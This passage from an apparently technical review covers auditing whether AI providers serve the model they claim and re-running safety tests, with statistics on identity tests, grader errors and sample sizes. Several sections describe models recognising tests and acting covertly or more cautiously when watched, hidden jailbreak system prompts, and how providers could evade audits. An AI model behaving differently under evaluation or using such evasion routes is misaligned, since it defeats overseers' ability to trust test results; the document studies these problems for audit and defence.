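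They then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its co-authors, is a co-founder of Together AI.

Ventor-QTest, from Wu and colleagues, uses much shorter answers and many more repeats. Each prompt asks the model to choose a digit from a short list. The auditor sends 12 such prompts 50 times each and counts the digits that come back, with a separate category for anything else. The reference endpoint has to reveal the probability it gives each digit, but the hosted model only has to return text. For one prompt, the divergence from the reference is

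D = Σ θᵢ ln(θᵢ / πᵢ),

where θᵢ is the share of the hosted model's answers in category i and πᵢ is the reference probability of that category. If the reference picks each of two digits half the time and the hosted model picks one of them 35 times in 50, D is about 0.08.

An honest service would also get a positive score, because 50 answers rarely split exactly in half. In this example chance alone adds about 0.01. Wu and colleagues therefore simulate 20,000 honest samples for each prompt and subtract their average score, b. They also smooth the counts slightly towards the reference, which is why the formula has D̂ instead of D. The final score averages over the J prompts:

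S = (1/J) Σ (D̂ⱼ − bⱼ).

The developer's own service scored −0.0007. The six outside services scored between 0.12 and 0.57, at a cost of about a third of a cent each.

An average can hide occasional large errors. Two of the outside services, DeepInfra and DigitalOcean, had almost the same score (0.12 and 0.13). In a second test, with 20 long answers from each service, DigitalOcean's largest deviation from the reference was 0.060, while DeepInfra's was 0.035, the same as that of the developer's own service. Wu and colleagues give no pass mark for these results, and 20 answers are too few to estimate how often such deviations occur.

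### Tests that need the weights

An auditor who holds the weights can also ask how likely the reference model was to write a particular answer. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues takes one answer from the hosted model for each of 100 prompts and generates 100 reference answers to each prompt locally. It gives every answer a score based on how highly the reference model ranked each token in it among the possible next tokens (the average logarithm of the ranks). The hosted answer's position among the reference answers is

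r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m,

where m is the number of reference answers and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the hosted answer scores above 73 of the 100 and ties with none, r is 0.73.

If the hosted model is the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts the n values of r from smallest to largest and measures how far they are from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

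ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

A large ω² means that the hosted model's answers are too often unusual for the reference model, or too often typical.

Zhu and colleagues also tested changes that bear directly on safety. They added hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak two models, and varied the share of answers that came from the altered model from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the detection rate for the jailbreak prompts was 86% to 90%. It was 39% to 64% for 4-bit quantization and only 5% to 13% for 8-bit quantization, which is only slightly above the false alarm rate.

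DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of the randomness from the comparison. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the noise. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the reference model would have chosen. For a token t that the provider returned, the test computes

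gap = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ),

where ℓᵢ is the reference model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise from the shared seed, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose T is 1, "yes" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, and "no" has a score of 1.5 and noise of 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the reference model answers "no". If the provider returned "no", the gap is zero, and if it returned "yes", the gap is 0.3.

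Small gaps also appear when the provider is honest, because different chips round numbers differently. But more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct set-ups, so the average gap over a few hundred or a few thousand tokens is very informative. DiFR separated 4-bit models from correctly run ones almost perfectly with 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision.

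The auditor needs extensive access: the weights, control of the seed and the provider's sampling code. Control of the seed is unnecessary at a temperature of zero, where there is no sampling noise, but a dishonest provider could serve the tested model for requests at that setting and a different model for the rest. Karvonen and colleagues also haven't evaluated the method on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text to speed up a large one.

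If the provider cooperates further, it can send a compressed summary of the model's internal calculations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used such summaries to detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. However, a provider could write the text with another model, then run the tested model over that text to produce the summary. This wouldn't save money, which is the main motive for cheating, but a provider could have other motives.

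The table compares the four methods.

| Method | Reference needed | Queries to the hosted model | False accusations | Detection | Changes it often misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers only | About 250 | 8.4–14.2% when only the chip differed | Median 77.4% across altered models | 16-bit instead of 32-bit weights |
| Wu and colleagues | Probabilities from a trusted endpoint | 600, one token each | Limit of 5%; one honest control, which passed | All six outside services | Average divergence well below 0.03; occasional lapses |
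| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 100 | 5.8–9.4% when only the chip differed | 39–64% for 4-bit models, averaged over shares | 8-bit models |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Weights, seed and sampling code | Enough for 300 tokens or more | Threshold set for 1% | Near-perfect for 4-bit models | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, for one model on mixed chips |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and changes. The false-accusation rates in the first and third rows are more comparable, because Zhu and colleagues ran both methods on the same three models, each time comparing a model with itself on a different type of GPU. Both methods had a false-accusation limit of 5%, and both exceeded it for every model, though in two cases the excess was small enough to be due to chance.

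### Authorised configurations

Honest providers change much more than their chips. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run code for software developers. The provider of such a service may switch extended reasoning on or off, change the sampling settings, add a system prompt or serve an official 8-bit copy, all without changing the model it claims to serve. A test that compares the service with one standard configuration treats each of these changes as a sign of substitution.

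Lu and colleagues instead make the authorised configurations part of the claim. The provider no longer claims to serve exactly what the auditor has as a reference, but to serve this model in one of a listed set of configurations. The lists in their experiments had six to nine entries, which they drew up from public information such as the model's documentation. An audit has four steps:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on fresh coding tasks in every authorised configuration and records how it behaves.
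2. The auditor gives the hosted service tasks of the same kind, through software that the auditor controls. One batch consists of three tasks in two variants each, so it takes six sessions. The auditor also sends separate short probes, including versions of the earlier tests.
3. For each configuration g, the auditor calculates how surprising the service's behaviour would be if an honest provider were using g.
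4. The auditor rejects the claim only if the behaviour is too surprising under every configuration on the list.

In step 3, the auditor measures how far the service's average score on each kind of session evidence is from the average recorded for configuration g. Shuffling results between the two groups 1,999 times shows how often chance produces a distance that large. The auditor combines these comparisons into one p-value for the sessions, p_in, and has one more p-value from each of the E probes. The p-value for the configuration is

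p_g = min{1, (1 + E) × min(p_in, p₁, …, p_E)}.

Multiplying by 1 + E compensates for having several chances to find a small p-value. The auditor rejects the claim if the largest p_g on the list is 5% or less.

This rule falsely accuses an honest provider at most 5% of the time. An honest provider is using one of the listed configurations, and the auditor would have to wrongly reject that configuration, along with all the others, to accuse it. Adding other configurations to the list can only make a false accusation less likely.

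The rule also requires a single configuration to account for all the evidence, so that a substitute can't pass by resembling one configuration in its coding sessions and another in its answers to the probes. When Lu and colleagues served a 4-bit copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration, their rule detected it in every audit. A looser rule, which let each kind of evidence match a different configuration, detected it in two thirds of them.

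The experiments tested the method on eight claims, three about open-weight models and five about hosted ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5. They used 44 models, 15 of them altered versions of the claimed models, and about 37,000 coding sessions. The table shows how often honest services failed the test.

| Evidence | Default configuration only | All authorised configurations |
| --- | --- | --- |
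| All evidence, one batch, Qwen3.5-27B | 68.6% | 1.4% |
| All evidence, one batch, the other seven claims | 5.6–86.8% | 0–7.1% |
| Coding sessions only, one batch, average for open-weight models | 23.7% | At most 3.9% |
| Coding sessions only, four batches, average for open-weight models | 37.0% | At most 3.9% |

Both columns use the same audit evidence, so they differ only because of what the auditor counted as honest. The 7.1% is above the promised 5%, but Lu and colleagues treat it as consistent with the limit because its 95% confidence interval includes 5%.

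### Why more queries made the errors worse

More data normally makes an audit more accurate, but when the default configuration was the only reference, four batches produced more false accusations than one. A service with reasoning switched off behaves differently from the default, and the size of that difference doesn't depend on how many tasks the auditor sends. Sending more tasks reduces the random error, so the test is more likely to detect the difference and lead to a false accusation against a service that is running the right model.

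Suppose an honest service runs an authorised configuration other than the default, and differs from the default by one standard error after one batch. A test against the default at the 5% level rejects the service about 17% of the time. Four batches halve the standard error, so the same difference becomes two standard errors, and the test rejects the service about 52% of the time. The rate approaches 100% as the number of batches grows. If the auditor instead compares the service with the configuration the service is using, the true difference is zero, and the rate stays at or below 5% for any number of batches.

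The earlier methods can also reject honest services. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Gao and colleagues' test and Zhu and colleagues' test both rejected every honest audit of Qwen3.5-27B in which the service had switched reasoning off. In the default configuration, Gao and colleagues' test rejected 14.6% of honest services.

Allowing a wider margin around the default doesn't solve this. Lu and colleagues found that the smallest margin that accepted every authorised configuration also accepted about three quarters of the substitutes. Three authorised configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default on the study's standardised scale, while three altered versions of the model were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. One of those altered versions had been modified to stop refusing requests. On coding tasks, switching off reasoning changed the model's behaviour more than removing its refusals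 did.

An auditor should therefore never treat a small distance in an identity test as evidence that the risk has changed only slightly. The version without refusals closely resembles the original on ordinary programming work, but it would probably give far more than 10 harmful answers to the invented provider's 1,000 requests.

### Detection and its limits

Lu and colleagues also compared detection rates with the threshold set so that 1% of audits of honest providers fail. On average, their method caught 97.0% of the substitutions, compared with 11.1% for Gao and colleagues' test and 2.9% for Zhu and colleagues' test. The two older tests were built for services whose settings stay fixed, and Lu and colleagues had to write their own version of Zhu's. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but details of the set-up alone can't explain such a large gap.

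The method did worst on merged models, which somebody makes by averaging the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. When the coding model Devstral was mixed with up to a quarter of its predecessor, every method performed badly. No test can fully overcome this. If δ is the average divergence per answer between the substitute and the most similar authorised configuration, any test with a false-accusation rate of at most α needs at least

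N ≥ 2(1 − α − β)² / δ

independent answers to keep the false-clearance rate at β. With α at 5% and β at 10%, a divergence of 0.001 requires at least 1,445 answers. Real tests need many more than this minimum. For a divergence of 0.03 the formula gives about 50, while Wu and colleagues' test needs about 620.

The formula also shows a drawback of a long list of authorised configurations, since each addition can lower δ by bringing the list closer to some substitute, but can never raise it. This gives a provider a reason to request a long list, so the auditor has reason to ask why each entry is there.

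For a testing claim, the list should contain only configurations that the provider tested or can show the safety results still apply to. If the list also included untested system prompts, the invented provider would pass, even though its figure of 10 in 1,000 came from a test with no system prompt.

Lu and colleagues' guarantee also covers only providers that use one listed configuration throughout the audit. An honest provider could fail because it recently added an unlisted system prompt, or because it uses servers with different numerical precision at the same time. The auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing on the list with the provider in advance and asking it to report changes, without revealing the audit date.

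### What a rejection shows

When a service fails an identity test, the auditor has evidence that it behaved differently from the reference on the tested prompts during the test period. The test can't show whether the cause was different weights, lower precision, a different system prompt, a software fault or a mistake by the auditor, let alone whether anyone intended the difference.

When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the service in every trial, while Zhu and colleagues' own test rejected it in only 19%. The high rejection rate had a harmless cause. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the comparison. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the service in 21% of trials.

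A rejection can also reflect a change the provider has disclosed. DeepInfra stated that it served the DeepSeek model at 8-bit precision, and its service failed Wu and colleagues' test. Whether that is a breach depends on what the provider promised, so the auditor should read the service's documentation before calling the result a substitution.

After a rejection, the auditor should first rule out formatting differences and ignored settings as the cause. The auditor should then ask the provider which configuration it was running and repeat the test against that configuration with new prompts. If the difference remains, the provider's safety results have not been shown to apply to the hosted model. They may still be roughly accurate for it, which the auditor can check by rerunning the safety test on the model that users get.

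### Providers that recognise an audit

A provider that can tell an auditor's queries from ordinary ones can pass every identity test by answering the auditor with the tested model and everyone else with a different one. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret beforehand only partly helps, because the provider sees each question when it arrives and may recognise its type. A separate problem is that the model itself may recognise a test and behave better during it.

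Some tests are much easier to recognise than others. A test that sends the same request for a digit 50 times stands out because few ordinary users do that. To make their test harder to recognise, Zhu and colleagues sent each prompt only once and took the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues measured how much realism helps by training a simple text classifier on ten leaked audits. When set to wrongly flag 1% of other traffic, the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from artificial coding tasks. It recognised at most 1.1% of audits built from real problems in the same software projects that other users were working on, which is no better than guessing.

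The short probes remain a weak point because a provider could recognise them and answer with the claimed model. Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that did this for half of the probes of one type. Detection of the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B fell to 15%, because that copy behaved too much like the original in the coding sessions. Substitutes that behaved differently in the sessions were still caught every time. An auditor who is worried about recognition should therefore give more weight to evidence from realistic tasks, even though that evidence won't reveal the most similar substitutes.

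A provider can also evade detection without recognising anything, by sending a random share of traffic to the substitute. With one batch, Lu and colleagues detected 71% to 100% of the services that diverted about a quarter of their traffic, depending on the model, and with four batches 87% to 100%. Smaller shares are harder to detect. If a provider diverts each query with probability ε, and the auditor sends N queries, no test with a false-accusation rate of at most α can have a detection rate above

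α + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

If a provider diverts a random 1% of requests to another model, a test with 100 queries and a 5% false-positive rate (α) has at most about a 68% chance of detecting it. The harm is also limited. If the tested model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the other model 5%, the overall rate rises only to 1.04%. Diverting particular users or subjects instead would be serious, and an auditor who never asks about those subjects from an ordinary account would not find out.

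Unannounced queries from ordinary accounts make selective service harder, because the provider has to guess which customers are auditors. The auditor should spread these queries over time and match them to what real users ask. An auditor with the weights can also apply DiFR to answers the provider has already given to consenting users, if somebody recorded the seeds and settings. Because the auditor chooses which answers to check after they are given, the provider can't have treated them differently. Attestation of each answer would give similar assurance without giving the auditor the weights.

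## Re-running the tests and comparing the results

Once an auditor knows which model a provider serves, they run the safety test again and compare the counts. The invented provider reported 10 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests. If the auditor's re-run gives 11, they have reproduced the reported result on the model now served. This is only indirect evidence that the provider ran the original test, because the provider could have copied the figure from the model's predecessor. If the new model's true rate is 1.1%, a re-run of 1,000 requests will stay below the cut-off of 16 harmful answers about 91% of the time.

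A re-run is better evidence of the original test if the provider committed beforehand to a list of the requests that drew harmful answers. Suppose the original test used 1,000 requests and ten are on the list. The auditor sends the same 1,000 requests and gets 22 harmful answers, eight of them to requests on the list. If failures were spread randomly across requests, the expected overlap would be only 0.22, so the provider almost certainly ran these requests on this model or a closely related one. The auditor still needs the hash of the weights to tell which, since a predecessor may fail on the same requests.

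### Comparing 22 harmful answers with 10

The usual way to compare two such counts is the two-proportion statistic,

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests, and p is the rate in both runs combined. Here p₁ is 1%, p₂ is 2.2% and p is 32/2,000, or 1.6%. The numerator is 0.012 and the denominator is 0.0056, so z is about 2.1. If the true rate was the same in both runs and the answers were independent, about 1.6% of such comparisons would give a z this high.

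That percentage comes from a normal approximation, which is rough for counts this small. An exact calculation gives 2.4%. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points, so the true increase could be negligible or more than twice the reported rate.

If the provider claimed that the true rate is at most 1%, the evidence against the claim is much stronger. A model with a rate of exactly 1% would give 22 or more harmful answers in only about 0.07% of re-runs. At the 5% level, the auditor needs 16 harmful answers to reject a claimed rate of 1%, but 20 to show by the exact test that the two runs differ, because a two-proportion test allows for chance in the provider's count as well as the auditor's.

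With the original transcripts, the auditor can also compare the runs request by request. Suppose the results are these:

| | Harmless in the re-run | Harmful in the re-run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless in the original | 976 | 14 |
| Harmful in the original | 2 | 8 |

The verdict changed for 16 requests. If the model were no more harmful than before, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that 14 or more of the 16 would be for the worse is only about 0.2%. If the two runs had no failures in common, the same calculation would give 2.5%. Knowing which requests failed therefore gives the auditor stronger evidence than knowing only the totals.

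Repeating the old requests can't show how the model handles others. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. An auditor with enough time should run both old and new requests, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. NIST has also launched a programme of independent evaluations on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

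### Innocent causes of a difference

Test scores can vary a lot even when the test setup stays the same. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one test of AI agents 23 times with the same 95 tasks and configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If chance affected each task independently, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. The agents took different steps each time, and the grader wrote new marking criteria for each run.

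Before reporting that a provider's rate has doubled, the auditor should rule out at least five innocent causes.

| Cause | How it could turn 10 into about 22 | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader | The auditor's grader wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless answers | Grade both sets of answers with the same grader |
| Prompts | The auditor uses other wordings or another system prompt | Repeat the run with the provider's exact text |
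| Sampling | The auditor takes two answers per request and counts a failure if either is harmful | Match the temperature, number of attempts and other settings |
| Safeguards | The provider tested with filters on, the auditor with filters off | Ask which filters were running, and test both ways |
| Clustered items | One weakness shows up in several similar requests | Count failures by group of similar requests |

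Prompts matter even more in tests with several turns, where a second model often plays the user. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the tested model, the model playing the user and the grading model. The tested model explained the most variation in the safety scores. Its partial η² (a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly a factor is related to the score) was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the model playing the user and 0.25 for the grader. An auditor who replaces the provider's simulated user with a more persistent one may find more failures even if the tested model hasn't changed.

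Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers at that setting, then sent the same requests to the same services again. A median of 2.8% of the verdicts changed on a benchmark graded by a classifier, and 25% changed on one that scored answers by their similarity to reference answers. Differences in hardware can also change the scores. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) predicted that scores computed on two types of graphics processor would agree within 0.05 for at least 95% of cases, but only 37% to 41% did.

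Safeguards can also hide a real change. Suppose the provider tested without filters and reported harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and the hosted model's unfiltered rate has since risen to 3%. If the public service's filters stop 60% of harmful answers, the auditor will count about 12 in 1,000 and wrongly conclude that the claim holds. Users of the filtered service may still be no worse off than the reported figure suggests.

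Clustered items make the difference look more certain than it is. If the requests come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance of the count rises by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 requests in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 1,000 requests then carry about as much information as 333 independent ones, and z falls from 2.1 to 1.2. A correlation above about 0.17 would bring z below 1.645, the usual cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

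An auditor can allow for this by resampling whole groups of requests instead of single answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applied this method to a ranking of eight models by how consistently they analysed the structure of prompts. The lowest-ranked model kept its place in 99% of the resampled data sets, but the middle four kept theirs in only 27% to 48%.

Matching the settings may be impossible, because providers and testers seldom publish all of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 98% of 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, lacked at least one of the minimum details needed to reproduce them. *SafetyRepro* (2026) argues that a score is reproducible only if it comes with its configuration and the software that ran the test. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments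 on a draft guide and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". If the provider won't supply the missing settings, the auditor can report only the new rate and the settings that produced it.

### Grader errors

Small grading errors matter a great deal when harmful answers are rare. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, q₁ the probability that the grader flags a harmful answer, and q₀ the probability that it passes a harmless one. On average, the grader flags a share of

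θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the auditor's grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag 10 harmful ones and about 12 harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 2.2%, more than double the true rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have labelled, then solving for the true rate:

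θ = (flagged share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With 22 flagged answers, this is (0.022 + 0.988 − 1) / 0.988, or about 1%. The correction is accurate only if the estimates are. If people label 200 harmless answers and the grader flags none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would be enough to explain the whole difference between 10 and 22. With so few flagged answers, it is better to have people read all 32 from both runs, plus a random sample of the rest to look for harmful answers that the graders missed.

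*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful). For the classifier it studied, this lowered the rate by about 16%. But the auditor has to measure precision on the same test that produced the reported rate. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and has 84% precision on a test where half the answers are harmful. It then wrongly flags about 17% of harmless answers. If the same grader is used on a test where only 1% of answers are harmful, just 5% of its flags will be correct.

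In the same study, the main problem with using general language models as graders was that they missed harmful answers, and correcting for precision doesn't help with that. Some also graded an answer on its opening sentence of refusal and overlooked the harmful content that followed. Gautam and colleagues found that their smallest grading model rated 44% of serious failures as minor or as passes, while two larger ones did so about 10% of the time.

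*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model graders with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. They overstated how often jailbreaks succeeded, especially for one attack that tries many variations of a prompt, because each try is another chance of a false alarm. Graders may do better on the plain requests in the invented test, but the auditor should check this.

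### How many requests a re-run needs

Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a claimed rate p₀ of 1% from a true rate p₁ of 3%, with a one-sided false-accusation rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. The normal approximation gives

n = {[1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}².

The two terms in the numerator come to 0.164 and 0.144, so n is (0.307 / 0.02)², or about 236, which an auditor might round up to 240. Smaller differences take many more requests to detect, about 790 for a true rate of 2% and about 2,830 for 1.5%.

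The exact binomial calculation shows that 240 requests are not quite enough. The cut-off has to be a whole number, and with a cut-off of five harmful answers, the auditor would falsely accuse 9.5% of honest providers. The auditor therefore has to use six, which lowers the false-accusation rate to 3.5% and the detection rate to about 73%. With 262 requests and the same cut-off, the detection rate reaches 80%. With 263, a cut-off of six would push the false-accusation rate slightly above the 5% limit, and raising the cut-off to seven would reduce the detection rate to 68%. Because adding requests can make the test worse, an auditor should calculate the exact rates before choosing a number.

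These figures treat the claimed 1% as a fixed number. To show that two runs differ when their true rates are 1% and 3%, the auditor needs about 600 requests in each run.

Sometimes the claim is that a failure almost never happens, and the auditor sees none. The formula for sampled inspection applies here too. If the failure rate is 1% or more, the chance of n clean trials in a row is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

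n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

so 299 clean trials put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The trials have to be independent, and 299 rewordings of one request would not count. A single failure ends such a test, so even quite safe models often fail it. Allowing one or two failures makes it easier for a safe model to pass, but requires more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
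| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |

### The two-stage proposal in *Bounding the Black Box*

An upper bound is useful to a regulator only if somebody has decided what failure rate is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose separating that decision from the measurement. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, itself, and works out the range of inputs it applies to, ε, with regulators in the field and the system's developers. The authority publishes both before the test. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society will tolerate.

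In the second stage, the developer measures the failure rate with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many small random changes to one input, such as adding noise to a picture, and records the system's confidence in its highest-ranked wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a random change would produce an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a safety margin to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The system gets its certificate if this bound is at most δ, and needs a new one after any material update.

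The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any set of independent measurements between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the margin for n measurements at confidence level 1 − α is

√[ln(1/α) / (2n)].

For 299 trials at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.1 percentage points. If no trial fails, its upper bound on the failure rate is 7.1%, while the exact binomial bound is 1%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 15,000 trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and that safe systems may fail because of it. They illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours. If that limit applied per input, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs. They present the example as a proof of concept and did not certify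 a real braking system.

RoMA also requires the confidence scores to follow a normal distribution, at least after a mathematical transformation. In tests of language models with random typing errors, the scores often didn't. The estimates in one of these tests were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest testing a different kind of change for which the scores are normally distributed, such as replacing words with similar ones. The resulting certificate would be valid for that change but wouldn't cover typing errors, which users will still make. The method also needs access to the confidence scores, which many hosted models don't return.

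The guarantee doesn't cover adversarial users, and Levy and Perl don't claim that it does. RoMA estimates how often random changes cause a failure, whereas an attacker searches for a change that works. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets a harmful answer. A user who rewords requests at random will rarely find it, so the system could meet a failure limit of 0.1%. But once someone finds that rewording and publishes it, everyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time. These users matter most for the invented provider because its test consists of harmful requests.

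An auditor could keep the two stages and replace RoMA with the exact binomial bound, which needs only a verdict on each answer and makes no assumption about confidence scores. The sample would still have to represent the range of inputs the authority chose. The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was more cautious about certification. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it called the science too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, but still considered them useful for checking what companies claim.

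### Models that recognise a test

A re-run can reproduce the original result exactly and still misrepresent how the model behaves in ordinary use. If the model detects that the 1,000 requests are a test and behaves better as a result, it will do so in the auditor's run as well as the provider's.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence that models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its models and found signs that they recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of the cases in a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research suggest that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. A model acted covertly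 more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning.

The Evaluation Differential is the difference between the two settings,

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is the rate when the same tasks look like ordinary use. Suppose the invented provider's model gives harmful answers to 1% of the test requests, but to 3% when the same requests appear in the middle of realistic conversations. The differential is −2 percentage points. If the provider claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 2%, the test result appears to support the claim although it is false.

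Averaging more test results can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. A model with a rate of 0% in tests and 2% in ordinary use averages 1% over an equal mix of the two, the same as a model with a rate of 1% in both. The auditor has to measure the two conditions separately, which takes about 600 requests in each if the rates are 1% and 3%, by the calculation above.

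Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by what remains of them after such a measurement:

- A claim that the model *can* do something survives, because one observed case is enough. They call it ED-stable.
- A claim about how often the model does something in use becomes weaker if the two conditions differ. The auditor can sometimes replace the single figure with a range. This claim is ED-degraded.
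- A claim that the rate in use stays below a limit is ED-inverted if the test result meets the limit but the rate in use does not.
- If nobody can build a realistic version of the task, or the auditor lacks the access to run it, the claim is ED-undetermined and the auditor should treat it as weakened.

Their audit procedure, TRACE, begins by writing down the claim in measurable form. The auditor then builds test-like and ordinary versions of the same tasks, and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. Next, the auditor looks for signs that the model recognises the test, runs both versions on the same model, and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them change its behaviour. The result is a narrower claim, printed beside the original one. A TRACE report has to include at least:

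- how the auditor matched the two versions, including system prompts, tools and any evaluator-specific markers
- the differential itself, with sample sizes, intervals, the uncertainty from grading and, for a claim about a limit, the limit fixed in advance
- the model version, access date, settings, number of queries and excluded cases
- which kinds of evidence were available, with a separate differential for each behaviour

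The reporting rules would make an audit much easier to check. It is less certain that the whole procedure works, because Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it only to three published cases and ran no new tests. A model may also detect signs of a test that people miss, so a measured difference of zero could mean that it detected them in both versions. The grader must judge both versions by the same standard, or a difference in grading will look like a difference in behaviour.

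Models from outside the leading companies can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found internal signals of this recognition that persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. It warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness the tester measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues that a model's behaviour depends on how it thinks about the test, so evaluators should report which kinds of thinking occurred instead of a single overall rate.

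### Looking for unusual patterns of answers

An auditor without a realistic version of the test can check whether the model's pattern of answers is plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. Here the questions are requests, the test-takers are language models, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

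P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is now the model's ability (here, how safely it tends to answer), b is the difficulty of the request, and a is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

For a model with θ = 1, the probability of a safe answer is 95% on an easy request (a = 1.5, b = −1) and 18% on a hard one (a = 1, b = 2.5). The probability that the model answers the easy request safely and fails on the hard one, which is the expected pattern, is 78%. The reverse pattern has a probability of less than 1%. One reversed pair would mean little, but many would suggest that something other than the model's usual tendencies is determining its answers.

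To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They told some models to do this for every request, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The auditor used 196 requests and set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Share |
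| --- | --- | --- |
| In its weakest category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Always | 11 of 31 | 35% |

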